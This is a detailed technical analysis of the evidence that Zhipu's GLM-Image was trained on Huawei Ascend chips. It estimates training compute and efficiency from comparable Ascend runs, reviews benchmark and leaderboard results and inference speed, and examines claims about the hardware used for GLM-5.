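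Even a large speedup can leave Ascend well behind Nvidia. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved 27 training programs from Nvidia's H100 to the Ascend 910C, a newer and faster chip than the 910B Zhipu used, and then used an AI agent to speed them up. The programs came from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the tuning made them 1.95 times as fast on average. Eight Ascend NPUs took 4.0 times as long as eight H100s before the tuning and 2.0 times as long afterward. The gain was much larger than the one Huawei reported for GLM-Image, but the programs used PyTorch, so the ratios don't apply to MindSpore.

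A comparison with Nvidia would also need its own baseline. On the most advanced contest program that Chen and colleagues tested, the H100s took 128 seconds with PyTorch's compiler and 338 seconds without it. The tuned Ascend version took 257 seconds and was half as fast as the compiled Nvidia program, but about 30% faster than the uncompiled one.

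## Scale and efficiency, and what comparable Ascend runs show

Zhipu and Huawei have published percentages for how much faster GLM-Image's training became, but almost nothing about how big the run was. The two announcements, the technical blog, the model card and Zhipu AI's GitHub repository all omit:

- the number of servers or NPUs
- how long training took
- the number of training images or tokens
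- the MFU, or the training speed in tokens per second
- hardware failures and the time lost to them
- energy use
- cost

*Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also points out that Zhipu did not say how many chips or how much processing the training took, which makes it hard to compare Huawei's efficiency with Nvidia's.

Training code would settle some of these questions, because its settings usually include the batch size and how the developer divided the model. But on 1 March 2026, six weeks after the release, the repository's documentation explained only how to run the finished model.

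### Estimating the amount of computation

As a formula, a run's MFU is

MFU = operations the model requires per second / (number of NPUs × peak rate of each)

Recalculating discarded intermediate results keeps the NPUs busier but doesn't raise the MFU, because only necessary operations count.

For a transformer, developers commonly estimate the necessary operations with

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2ND. The backward pass has two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, which adds 4ND. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Ascend, uses the same weighting, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass.

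As an illustration, suppose that Zhipu trained its 9-billion-parameter generator on one billion images at 256 tokens each, and ignore the text tokens. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number of images. Then

C = 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (2.56 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations.

To convert this into server time, we need the peak rate of the 910B, for which published figures run from about 295 to 400 trillion operations per second. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 400 trillion for the 910B1 grade and 376 trillion for the 910B2, which suggests that the published figures differ because they describe different grades. An Atlas 800T A2 has eight NPUs, so its peak is between 2.0 × 10²⁰ and 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per day. The table gives the resulting server-days (one server working for one day) for a billion images, with ranges that reflect the uncertainty about the grade.

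| Assumed MFU | 256 tokens per image | 4,096 tokens per image |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250–340 | 4,000–5,400 |
| 30% | 170–230 | 2,700–3,600 |
| 40% | 125–170 | 2,000–2,700 |

At 30% MFU, 100 servers would process the small images in about two days and the large ones in about a month. Most of the training time therefore depends on how many images Zhipu used in the last training stage, when images had up to 4,096 tokens.

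The formula leaves out part of the attention calculation, in which the network compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a network with 40 layers and a width of 4,096, as in GLM-4-9B-0414, the omitted part adds about 0.5% to the compute at 256 tokens and 7% at 4,096. A caption of 250 tokens would nearly double the compute for a 256-token image in the early stage, but would add only about 6% for a 4,096-token image.

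Geng and colleagues pretrained X-Omni on 713 billion tokens, which is a less arbitrary value for D. Training GLM-Image's generator on that many tokens would take about 3.9 × 10²² operations, or 460 to 630 server-days at 30% MFU.

All these estimates exclude the diffusion decoder, image preparation, reinforcement learning and any failed attempts. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to estimate because of the networks that score the images. *Refining Words in Pictures* lists three kinds of reward for each half of GLM-Image, including one from a model that checks whether hands look anatomically correct.

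### The claim of 64 NPUs

A developer wrote on the Chinese site Juejin that GLM-Image was trained on a cluster of 64 cards, which would be eight servers, but cited no source. Nothing that Zhipu or Huawei published supports the number.

The post is unreliable on other points. It says the software was MindSpore 2.0, although version 2.3 had come out in July 2024. It also says the image encoder has 9.8 million parameters, but the encoder in GLM-Image's tokenizer has about a billion.

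The arithmetic doesn't rule out 64 NPUs, though. At 30% MFU, eight servers could train the generator on 713 billion tokens in 58 to 79 days, which is a reasonable length for a project like this. They would need about a year for a billion full-size images.

### China Telecom's runs with MindSpore

The best published comparison is TeleChat, a series of language models from the state-owned operator China Telecom. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the company moved from 640 Nvidia A100s to a cluster of about 8,000 Ascend NPUs and trained its largest model with MindSpore. The cluster is from Huawei's A2 generation, and its servers have the same number of NPUs and the same kinds of connections as the Atlas 800T A2.

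The model is dense, so every token passes through all 115 billion parameters. Pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula. That is 500 times as many as in the illustration with a billion small images, and about 180 times as many as in the estimate based on X-Omni. MindSpore and this generation of servers had therefore already handled a training job that was probably much larger than the one for GLM-Image's generator.

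Wang and colleagues report the MFU for four setups:

| NPUs | Tokens per training example | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8,000 | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8,000 | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8,000 | 34.1% |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 34.5% |

The efficiency hardly fell as the cluster grew, but the engineers had to work for this. They used pipeline parallelism, in which each group of NPUs holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The batch goes through in small portions called microbatches. At the beginning of each step, the later groups have nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches them, and at the end the NPUs run out of work one group after another. With p groups and m microbatches, the share of time lost to this "bubble" is

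(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The 512-NPU setup had eight groups of NPUs in each pipeline. If each microbatch held one example, there were 16 microbatches per pipeline, and the NPUs were idle for 7/23, or 30%, of the time. Using 4,096 NPUs required more copies of the pipeline, which left only eight microbatches for each and would have raised the idle share to 7/15, or 47%. Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving each group two separate sets of layers instead of one continuous set, so that later groups could start sooner. This halved the waiting time and brought the idle share back to 30%.

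GLM-Image's generator fits in a single server, so Zhipu didn't need a pipeline and could avoid the bubble. But a small model has smaller operators, so the NPU is more likely to wait for the host. Low MFU is common with small models on Nvidia chips too. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on language models for Turkish law, reports 18.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model on H100s and about 20% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The range of 20% to 40% in the server-day table seems reasonable for GLM-Image, but the TeleChat results aren't precise enough to narrow it.

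A chip with a higher MFU can also be slower. An H100 at 20% MFU does about 200 trillion useful operations per second, while a 910B at 34% does between 100 and 136 trillion.

### Hardware failures and hidden slowdowns

Wang and colleagues are unusually open about hardware failures. They recorded 184 during pretraining, including 36 in the optical modules that connect servers and 33 in the NPUs' high-bandwidth memory. They attributed only eight directly to the NPUs or their AI cores. After improvements to inspection and recovery, the core hardware ran for an average of four days between failures, and the longest uninterrupted training period was 288 hours, or 12 days. The four-day average can't cover all 184 failures, because that many would take two years at that rate. It probably describes the later, steadier part of the run, or leaves out faults that didn't stop training.

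The engineers still had trouble interpreting error codes and finding the server where a fault had started. If the failure rate is proportional to cluster size, a cluster with a tenth as many NPUs would run for about 40 days between failures, so Zhipu may have had few interruptions.

China Telecom's next series shows how easily an Ascend cluster can lose speed without failing. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three models with 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, trained with MindSpore on up to 8,192 NPUs. The NPUs have a power-saving mode that lowers the clock speed when operators are very short. The models used many short operators, so the chips kept slowing down during training. Changing a firmware threshold raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 NPUs. A customer would have had difficulty finding this without help from Huawei, whose employees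 co-wrote the report.

The same engineers reserved CPU cores for training so that monitoring programs couldn't interrupt it. This gained 1% to 2% in small experiments and 10% to 15% on large clusters. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a later run in which similar measures gained 1% to 2% on 512 NPUs and 5% to 10% on 8,192. Large clusters benefit more because one delayed server holds up all the others.

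Liu and colleagues also give an example of the numerical errors that can appear when a model changes platforms. Before one large run, they compared training on two kinds of hardware. The initial loss matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the results diverged after the backward pass because the frameworks applied AdamW's weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters, in different ways. The loss curves agreed once they fixed this.

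For all this detail, Liu and colleagues describe the MFU only as "high" and give no figure.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei's Pangu Team reported an MFU of 30.0% in May 2025 for Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE). In most of its layers, a router sends each token to eight of 256 small networks, called experts, and one further expert processes every token. Only 39 billion parameters are active for each token, which reduces arithmetic but requires a lot of communication, because a token's experts may be on different NPUs.

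The team chose the model's shape using a simulator that estimated the time for every calculation, memory access and transfer, then combined these into a time for the whole training step. In a test with a small model on 128 NPUs, a step took 3.40 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.03. For the full model on about 6,000 NPUs, it took 17.20 seconds, compared with an estimated 15.49. Both estimates were about 10% too low, mainly because the simulator assumed that work was perfectly distributed and transfers overlapped ideally. This error matters little for ranking designs if it affects all of them about equally.

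Expert parallelism, which distributes the experts among NPUs, caused the most communication. Ordinarily, each NPU sends every token directly to the NPUs that hold its experts, often over the slow network between servers. The Pangu Team split this exchange into two steps. NPUs in the same position in different servers first share their tokens. Each server then keeps the tokens that its own experts need and distributes them over the faster HCCS links. The two steps use different hardware, so they can overlap. The program also runs both alongside calculations for other microbatches. The team says it hid 95% of the communication this way.

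The team also saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results and moving others to the CPU. It recalculated only results that took up a lot of memory for the time they took to produce, such as the outputs of simple functions inside the experts, rather than the entire layers that programs often recalculate.

The team published the cumulative effect of its changes, from which the gain at each step follows:

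| Change | MFU relative to the start | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recalculation and moving data to the CPU | 1.158 | 15.8% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 1.286 | 11.1% |
| Reducing delays on the host | 1.492 | 16.0% |
| Fused operators | 1.587 | 6.4% |

Huawei's reported gains for GLM-Image, 20% from issuing operators faster and 10% from overlapping communication, are close to the Pangu Team's corresponding gains, which makes them more believable. Huawei measured both, however, so this isn't independent confirmation. The Pangu Team also used software based on PyTorch instead of MindSpore. Its work on experts wouldn't have helped Zhipu, because GLM-Image's generator is a dense model.

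The Pangu results also show how much an MFU figure depends on how it is calculated. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per NPU. The 6ND formula, which counts six operations per active parameter for each token, gives 6 × 39 billion × 243 ≈ 57 trillion operations per second per NPU. That is only 14% to 19% of the published peak rates for the 910B, compared with the reported MFU of 30.0%. Attention probably explains much of the difference, because the formula mostly leaves it out and it takes a lot of computation in this model, which has 128 attention heads per layer. The team may also have used a different peak rate. The gap between Pangu's 30.0% and TeleChat2's 34% is therefore weak evidence of which team used its chips better.

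The improvement within the Pangu project is easier to interpret. An earlier version on about 4,000 NPUs had an MFU of 18.9% and processed 0.61 million tokens per second. Total speed rose 2.4-fold, but a good part of this came from adding NPUs. Speed per NPU rose about 60%, in line with the change in MFU.

### MindVL

Unlike TeleChat2 and Pangu Ultra MoE, MindVL works with images. Chen and colleagues at Huawei presented it in September 2025 and say they trained it "end-to-end" on Ascend NPUs. It answers questions about pictures and documents but produces only text, so it's a partial comparison for an image generator.

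The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, combines an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with the language model Qwen3. Chen and colleagues first trained only the module connecting the two, on 256 billion tokens. They then trained all the parameters on another 179 billion tokens, and finished with 12 billion tokens of carefully selected instructions. A larger version, with 671 billion parameters, uses DeepSeek-V3 as its language model.

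The paper reports that the small version of MindVL slightly outscored Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging 86.5 against 86.4 on six tests, after training on 447 billion tokens, compared with at least 4.1 trillion for the Qwen model. The large version used about 3% as much data as Qwen2.5-VL-72B and scored 91.0 against 89.6. However, MindVL's image encoder came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so it had already learned from data that the comparison leaves out. Chen and colleagues also used that model to relabel some training examples. The figures therefore describe only the additional data MindVL needed, which would presumably have been about the same on Nvidia chips.

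A more relevant test for Ascend compared models trained on the same data with the team's own software and with Llama-Factory, a framework popular with Nvidia users. The scores differed by no more than 1.5 points. The software needed changes for images. Huawei's CANN 8.0 was slow at convolutions, which vision models use to turn small patches of a picture into numbers. The team replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications, which suit the NPU's cube units. It also packed examples of different lengths into sequences of nearly equal length, so that NPUs with short examples didn't have to wait for the others. Zhipu faced a similar problem with pictures of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and may have solved it the same way.

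### DeepSeek's reported failure

Companies rarely publish papers about training runs they gave up on. Huawei wrote the reports on Pangu and MindVL, and Wang and colleagues thank its engineers for helping develop and optimize TeleChat2. These are all successful projects with expert support, so their efficiency is probably better than an ordinary customer would get.

The best-known account of a failed Ascend run is from the Financial Times, which reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips, with the authorities' encouragement. According to the newspaper's sources, persistent technical problems forced DeepSeek to return to Nvidia for training and keep Ascend for inference. Huawei had sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a successful run.

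The newspaper attributed this to three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Their account is decent evidence that DeepSeek had serious difficulties, but without logs or measurements we can't tell whether the chips, the network or the software caused them. It is also consistent with the successes, because DeepSeek was probably training a far larger model than GLM-Image's generator, with its own unusual operators and a fast schedule. DeepSeek's experience mainly shows that help from Huawei didn't guarantee success in 2025, even for one of China's strongest engineering teams.

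### Whether GLM-Image was the first

News reports gave several versions of Zhipu's claim to be first, and some are easier to defend than others. eWeek called GLM-Image China's first AI model trained fully on domestic technology. This is wrong if it refers to the chips and framework, since China Telecom had described TeleChat2 six months earlier and Pangu Ultra MoE came even before that.

Zhipu's own wording, as reported by Invezz, has two more qualifiers, "state-of-the-art" and "multimodal". "Multimodal" excludes TeleChat2 and Pangu Ultra MoE, but not MindVL, which is four months older than GLM-Image. It also applies to Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and speech that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced in 2021 and developed with Ascend and MindSpore.

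MindVL started from weights that other companies had trained, including those of a model DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. GLM-Image also builds on earlier weights, including some that Google trained on its own chips, so disqualifying MindVL for using borrowed weights would also disqualify GLM-Image.

The claim therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "state-of-the-art", which has no fixed definition. In the MindVL paper's comparison, the larger version of MindVL had the best average on reading documents and charts but trailed several models on mathematics and science. *Refining Words in Pictures* similarly describes GLM-Image as the leading open model at rendering text but middling at following prompts. If text rendering is enough to make GLM-Image state-of-the-art, MindVL should also qualify for its document and chart reading.

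*Refining Words in Pictures* also reports a different version of the claim, that GLM-Image is the first *open-source* multimodal model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The word "open-source" might exclude MindVL, since Chen and colleagues promised to publish their training software but didn't mention the weights in that promise. It doesn't exclude Open-Sora Plan 1.5, an open video generator from a project led by Peking University. Its developers released it in June 2025 and said they had trained it entirely on Ascend chips and that it performed about as well as Tencent's HunyuanVideo.

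GLM-Image may be the first competitive open model to generate still images with a large autoregressive network trained on Ascend. This narrower claim is more likely to be true because none of the earlier models discussed here fits that description. It also requires only the generator to have been trained on Ascend, which both companies specifically say it was.

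## Tests of the finished model

Zhipu called GLM-Image state-of-the-art, citing benchmark results it published with the model in January 2026. The model did very well at drawing text and less well on general tests, and outsiders have since ranked it fairly low among image generators.

### Zhipu's benchmark results

| Test | What it measures | GLM-Image's score |
|---|---|---|
| CVTG-2K | Share of words drawn correctly in pictures with several pieces of text | 0.9116 |
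| LongText-Bench | Accuracy of long passages of text | 0.9524 in English, 0.9788 in Chinese |
| OneIG-Bench | A mix of skills, including prompt following, lettering and style | 0.528 in English, 0.511 in Chinese |
| DPG-Bench | Following long, detailed descriptions | 84.78 |
| TIIF-Bench ("TIFF" in Zhipu's table) | Following instructions in short and long prompts | 81.01 short, 81.02 long |

The prompts in CVTG-2K describe scenes such as posters, advertisements and street views, each with two to five separate pieces of text. Software reads the lettering in the generated picture and measures how many words are correct. If a sign should say GRAND OPENING SALE and one letter is wrong, the word accuracy is two thirds. GLM-Image came first in Zhipu's table. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, it beat Alibaba's open models Z-Image (86.7%) and Qwen-Image-2512 (86.0%), and ByteDance's proprietary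 Seedream 4.5 (89.9%). Its lead over Z-Image would be wider on whole signs. If errors were independent, GLM-Image would get every word right on 40% of ten-word signs, and Z-Image on 24%.

Zhipu had trained the model for tests of text rendering, using a character-recognition model to reward legible text during reinforcement learning. The improvement is real, since people can read the text too, but a high score doesn't mean the rest of the picture looks good. Zhipu published no tests of aesthetic quality.

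Zhipu also said that GLM-Image ranked first among open-source models on LongText-Bench. It did in Chinese, but in English Qwen-Image-2512 scored higher, at 0.956. The difference is less than half a percentage point and has little practical importance.

*LLaDA-Image* (2026), a September paper about a newer open image generator, collects the scores of many competitors. Its text-rendering tables omit GLM-Image, but the model's January results would still compare well with the scores listed. The highest CVTG-2K word accuracy in those tables is 0.887, for SenseNova U1.5 Preview. However, the paper gives Qwen-Image-2512 a score of 0.838, while Zhipu's table gives it 0.860, so a lead of two or three points between separately published results is not very reliable.

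GLM-Image trailed several open models on the general tests. On DPG-Bench, it scored 84.78, compared with 88.32 for Alibaba's original Qwen-Image and 88.14 for Z-Image. But *LLaDA-Image* says that scores on this benchmark are now clustered near the top and that its rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that GLM-Image makes worse pictures.

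The diffusion decoder and its Glyph Encoder draw the letters, and it is unclear whether Zhipu trained either on Ascend. GLM-Image's middling results on following prompts depend more on the generator, so they may be better evidence about training on Ascend than its best results, which are for rendering text.

### Independent tests

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 image generators in *Qwen-Image-Bench* on 1,000 prompts, each in a Chinese and an English version. GLM-Image came last on the Chinese prompts with 48.19 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first with 64.69. *LLaDA-Image* lists scores for 25 models on the English prompts, and GLM-Image is also last there, with 47.86.

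A judge model scored the pictures on up to 56 criteria, such as text accuracy, anatomy and physical logic. Each criterion gets 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. GLM-Image scored about 48, the same as a model that passed four fifths of the criteria, failed the rest and excelled at none. The team trained the judge on more than 130,000 examples rated by 80 art-school graduates, who didn't know which model had made each picture. The judge ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order as human experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the Chinese prompts (1 would mean the same order).

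The team works at Alibaba, which competes with Zhipu. It doesn't seem to have favored its employer much, since the original Qwen-Image finished third from last. GLM-Image was also practically tied with Kling Image 2.1, which scored 48.26. GLM-Image's clearest weakness was matching the prompt, where it scored lowest of the 18 models. It did slightly better on basic image quality, where it beat two others.

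GLM-Image didn't keep its advantage in lettering either. Li and colleagues name four models that scored above 60 on text accuracy and two related criteria, and GLM-Image isn't one of them. This may be because GLM-Image needs quotation marks around any text it should draw, and a general set of prompts may not always include them.

Public voting gives a similar picture. On the website Arena, users see two images made from the same prompt and choose one without knowing which models made them. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A model rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with a probability of

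1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

On 19 January 2026, five days after the release, Arena (2026) ranked GLM-Image 35th of 42 models. In February it was 40th of 46, with a rating of 1013 from 4,680 votes, according to the copy of the rankings in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). Qwen-Image-2512 was rated 1139, so voters would have preferred GLM-Image's picture to Qwen-Image-2512's about a third of the time. GLM-Image would have beaten the leader, GPT Image 1.5, about a fifth of the time.

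Many newer models have since appeared. At the end of September 2026, GLM-Image ranked 104th of 165 entries on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with a rating of 889. The leader, a version of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, had 1195. Twenty-two of the entries above GLM-Image had open weights, though some were variants of the same model. The original Qwen-Image was one point below GLM-Image, effectively a tie.

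In late November, ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image ranking in 11th place, the highest of any Chinese model, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). GLM-Image is now an older open model with unusually good lettering, but it is well behind the leaders in overall appeal.

### Image quality as evidence about Ascend

The results show that Zhipu's training produced a working model. A serious error in the gradients, or a run that became unstable and never recovered, would probably have produced a generator that couldn't arrange a coherent picture around several pieces of text. If Zhipu trained the generator on Ascend, as it says, the NPUs, CANN and MindSpore were accurate enough to train it.

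Testers can't tell from the images how fast or expensive the training was, or how many runs failed first. Zhipu could have reached the same scores with 64 NPUs or 1,000, and at an MFU of 15% or 40%.

The low rankings also don't show that Ascend made the model worse. GLM-Image differs from its competitors in data, size, design and post-training, and any of these could matter more than the chips. To isolate the effect of the hardware, Zhipu would have to train the same network on the same data on both Ascend and Nvidia chips, preferably several times on each, because even runs on the same chips differ a little. Neither company has published such a comparison.

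### The speed of GLM-Image on Ascend

LMSYS's post *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* gave the first detailed measurements of GLM-Image's speed on Ascend in August 2026, seven months after the model's release. The post is about SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and Huawei engineers contributed to the work. The times below are in seconds per image.

| Setup | NPUs | Generator | Decoder | Total |
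|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 | 122.8 | 31.6 | 154.6 |
| Generator moved to SGLang's own runtime | 1 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 78.3 |
| The same, with both parts split across four NPUs | 4 | 26.1 | 9.0 | 35.2 |

The generator took 79% of the time in the original program because it produces tokens one after another. It needs about 1,280 passes through the network for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, including those for the compact version, while the decoder needs 30 to 50.

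Each of the generator's passes also leaves the chip's cube units idle more than 99% of the time. The NPU has to read all 18 gigabytes of weights from memory to produce one token, which takes about 11 milliseconds on a 910B. The arithmetic for that token, about 18 billion operations, would take only 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Because of the memory reads, 1,280 tokens take at least 14 seconds however good the software is.

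The original program, which ran the generator with a general-purpose library from the US company Hugging Face, was much slower than this limit. LMSYS attributes the improvement to better memory reuse, continuous batching and graph execution. Software therefore probably caused much of the original delay, as it did in the training program before Huawei sped up operator issuing.

Using four NPUs made the decoder 3.5 times as fast but the generator only 1.8 times as fast. When several NPUs share the generator, they must exchange results in every layer for every token, and each exchange is too small to use the links efficiently.

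A better way to speed up the generator is to produce several images together, because the NPU can then use each weight it reads for all of them. LMSYS tested this with different settings from those in the table above, so the times in the following table can be compared only with each other.

| Images processed together | Generator, total seconds | Generator, seconds per image | Decoder, total seconds | Decoder, seconds per image |
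|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 25.9 | 3.2 | 112.2 | 14.0 |
| 32 | 33.2 | 1.0 | 420.6 | 13.1 |

The generator takes only 63% longer to process a batch of 32 images than a single image. The decoder gains nothing from batching, because one image already gives the NPU plenty of arithmetic to do. The developers therefore used two of a server's 16 NPUs to run the generator on large batches and gave each of the other 14 its own copy of the decoder. Only the tokens and some details of each request have to pass between the two parts. This split raised output from 0.2 to 0.74 images per second and cut the average wait from 90 seconds to 37. Output could still increase, since 14 decoders taking 12.2 seconds per image could make at most 1.15 images per second.

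None of these times can be converted into a training speed. During pretraining, all the tokens in the example picture are already available, so the generator can process up to 4,096 of them in one pass. The cube units therefore do far more calculations for each weight the NPU reads. In reinforcement learning, however, the generator has to produce new pictures token by token before the program can score them. A slow generator would have delayed that phase, though Zhipu could have reduced the delay by making many pictures at once. The post also doesn't compare Ascend with Nvidia.

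### A field study of larger models

Yu's July 2026 study is less favorable about running models on Ascend. It describes two services run on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One used a 300-gigabyte language model to grade answers from 20 other models on questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. The other used a 540-gigabyte model to answer questions about images. Both eventually worked after the twelve changes to the source code.

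The study sorts the problems into eight groups, from missing operators and numerical faults to unhelpful error messages. Several would affect anyone running a service. When the NPUs failed under load, they reported numerical codes that gave little indication of the cause. Yu couldn't fix these faults from the serving program, and instead ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. Starting the service took several minutes. Some errors appeared only with the first real request, because the startup tests used different parts of the code.

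The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests were waiting, more of them failed, and total output fell. Yu blames the operator library and the scheduler. GLM-Image's generator kept gaining from larger batches up to 32 images, so the low limit is probably specific to the grading service's model and serving program, not general to Ascend.

The study describes two deployments and doesn't compare their speed with that of Nvidia hardware. Unlike GLM-Image's generator, both models were mixtures of experts with an unusual form of attention. The twelve repairs were to the serving program, not to MindSpore.

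The faults inside CANN's operators are more relevant to training. Such a crash would stop a training run and force it to restart from the last saved weights. But these crashes may be uncommon with well-tested models. China Telecom attributed few of the hardware failures in its much larger training run directly to the NPUs.

Silent errors are more dangerous in training than crashes, and Yu recommends looking for them by comparing a model layer by layer with a trusted version on other hardware. This would have been harder for GLM-Image's new image-token layers than for the language model Zhipu started from, because the new layers had no finished version to compare against. Zhipu would have had to run the same untrained layers on both kinds of hardware.

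## What Zhipu and others trained on Ascend afterwards

By December 2026, China Telecom had pretrained a far larger model than GLM-Image on Ascend and published a detailed report on it. Zhipu kept releasing GLM-5 language models, but its publications about Chinese chips covered running those models, not training them. Many articles missed this difference, and some still state as fact that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Ascend.

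### The claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Ascend

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, four weeks after GLM-Image. It is a mixture of experts with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

about 175 times the X-Omni-based estimate for GLM-Image's generator. If Zhipu had done this on Ascend, nobody could call GLM-Image an isolated experiment.

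Several sources say that GLM-5 was trained on Ascend chips. The article *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* says it used 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has evidently been expanded since its first version, also says the model was trained entirely on the 910B. A Hugging Face blog post, *GLM-5*, adds that the training used MindSpore. It credits the story to Reuters but notes that Zhipu hadn't confirmed it.

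Reuters, however, reported on 11 February, based on Zhipu's press release, that GLM-5 was "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference", and named Ascend along with products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The wording is confusing because "developed" suggests training, but the list of manufacturers only makes sense for inference. Each manufacturer has its own software layer, so splitting one training run among all four would be extremely difficult, while a finished model can run on each kind of chip separately. The Decoder also described GLM-5 as running on both Nvidia and Chinese chips, with Zhipu promising only "reasonable throughput" on the Chinese ones.

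The section on Chinese chips in Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), is also about inference. Zhipu adapted the model to seven Chinese platforms and uses Ascend as its example. It wanted to fit GLM-5 into a single Atlas 800T A3, a newer server than the one it named for GLM-Image. This server has 1,024 gigabytes of memory across 16 NPUs, but GLM-5's weights take up 1,488 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Zhipu therefore stored the experts' weights as 4-bit integers and most of the others as 8-bit integers, which brings the total well under the limit.

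Training GLM-5 takes much more memory than running it. Zhipu used Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average for each parameter, where AdamW keeps two. At roughly 12 bytes per parameter, the parameters, gradients and averages take up 8.9 terabytes, enough to fill nine of these servers before any training data is loaded. Compressing GLM-5 to run on one Ascend server is an achievement, but it is not evidence that anyone trained the model on such servers.

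Two details in the technical report contradict the claim that training took place *entirely* on Ascend. For each new token, GLM-5 selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. During reinforcement learning, Zhipu tried several operators for this selection, including a CUDA version whose results varied slightly from run to run. The model deteriorated after a few steps with that version, so Zhipu switched to a slower but consistent PyTorch operator. CUDA code doesn't run on Ascend, so at least some of these experiments used other hardware. Zhipu also generated its reinforcement learning examples in FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. The 910B and 910C don't natively support FP8, which is presumably why the Ascend version of GLM-5 uses integers.

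The evidence on pretraining is weaker, but Zhipu most likely pretrained GLM-5 on Nvidia GPUs. The technical report's section on training infrastructure mentions GPUs without naming a chip, and Zhipu elsewhere uses "Chinese GPU ecosystems" for a group that includes Ascend, so "GPUs" could include Ascend chips. The best argument against Ascend is that neither Zhipu nor Huawei announced pretraining GLM-5 on it. In January, both announced the training of a 16-billion-parameter image model on Ascend. A flagship model 46 times that size would have been much bigger news, and neither company would have had a reason to keep quiet about it.

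The figure of 100,000 chips makes the story less believable. At 30% MFU, that many 910Bs would finish GLM-5's pretraining in about a week. The largest cluster in the published Ascend training reports discussed here is China Telecom's, described below, which had about a twelfth as many chips.

### GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4

On 17 June Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and announced that its online service for the model relied on several Chinese computing platforms. 东方财富网's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2，适配华为昇腾、摩尔线程、沐曦等国产算力平台* (2026) lists eight brands of chip, including Ascend, that could run the model from the day of its release. Zhipu also expected Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950 systems to provide strong support for GLM-5.2. The article does not mention training hardware.

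In late August, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-Flash, a 300-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports Zhipu's claim that it served the model from a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips, at an efficiency and cost per token comparable to those of mainstream Nvidia GPUs. Before the official launch, developers had been using the model under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it, and it reached the top of the weekly usage rankings, so the cluster apparently handled heavy real traffic.

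It is unknown how much Ascend contributed to this. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the chips might come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, but Zhipu hasn't confirmed this. The cost comparison is hard to interpret because Zhipu's phrase covers many Nvidia GPUs of very different speeds. A slow chip can match a fast one on cost per token if it is cheap enough.

Running inference on 100,000 chips is also technically much easier than training on them. An operator can divide the cluster into thousands of groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own users, and if one group fails, the others keep running. In training, the groups can't work independently like this because every chip takes part in every step. The August figure is therefore good evidence that Zhipu could serve a popular model without depending on new US chips, but almost no evidence of how it trained that model.

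Zhipu added GLM-5.4 to its subscription service for programmers on 23 November. When TechNode covered the release in *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), Zhipu hadn't yet published the model's size, design, test results or training hardware.

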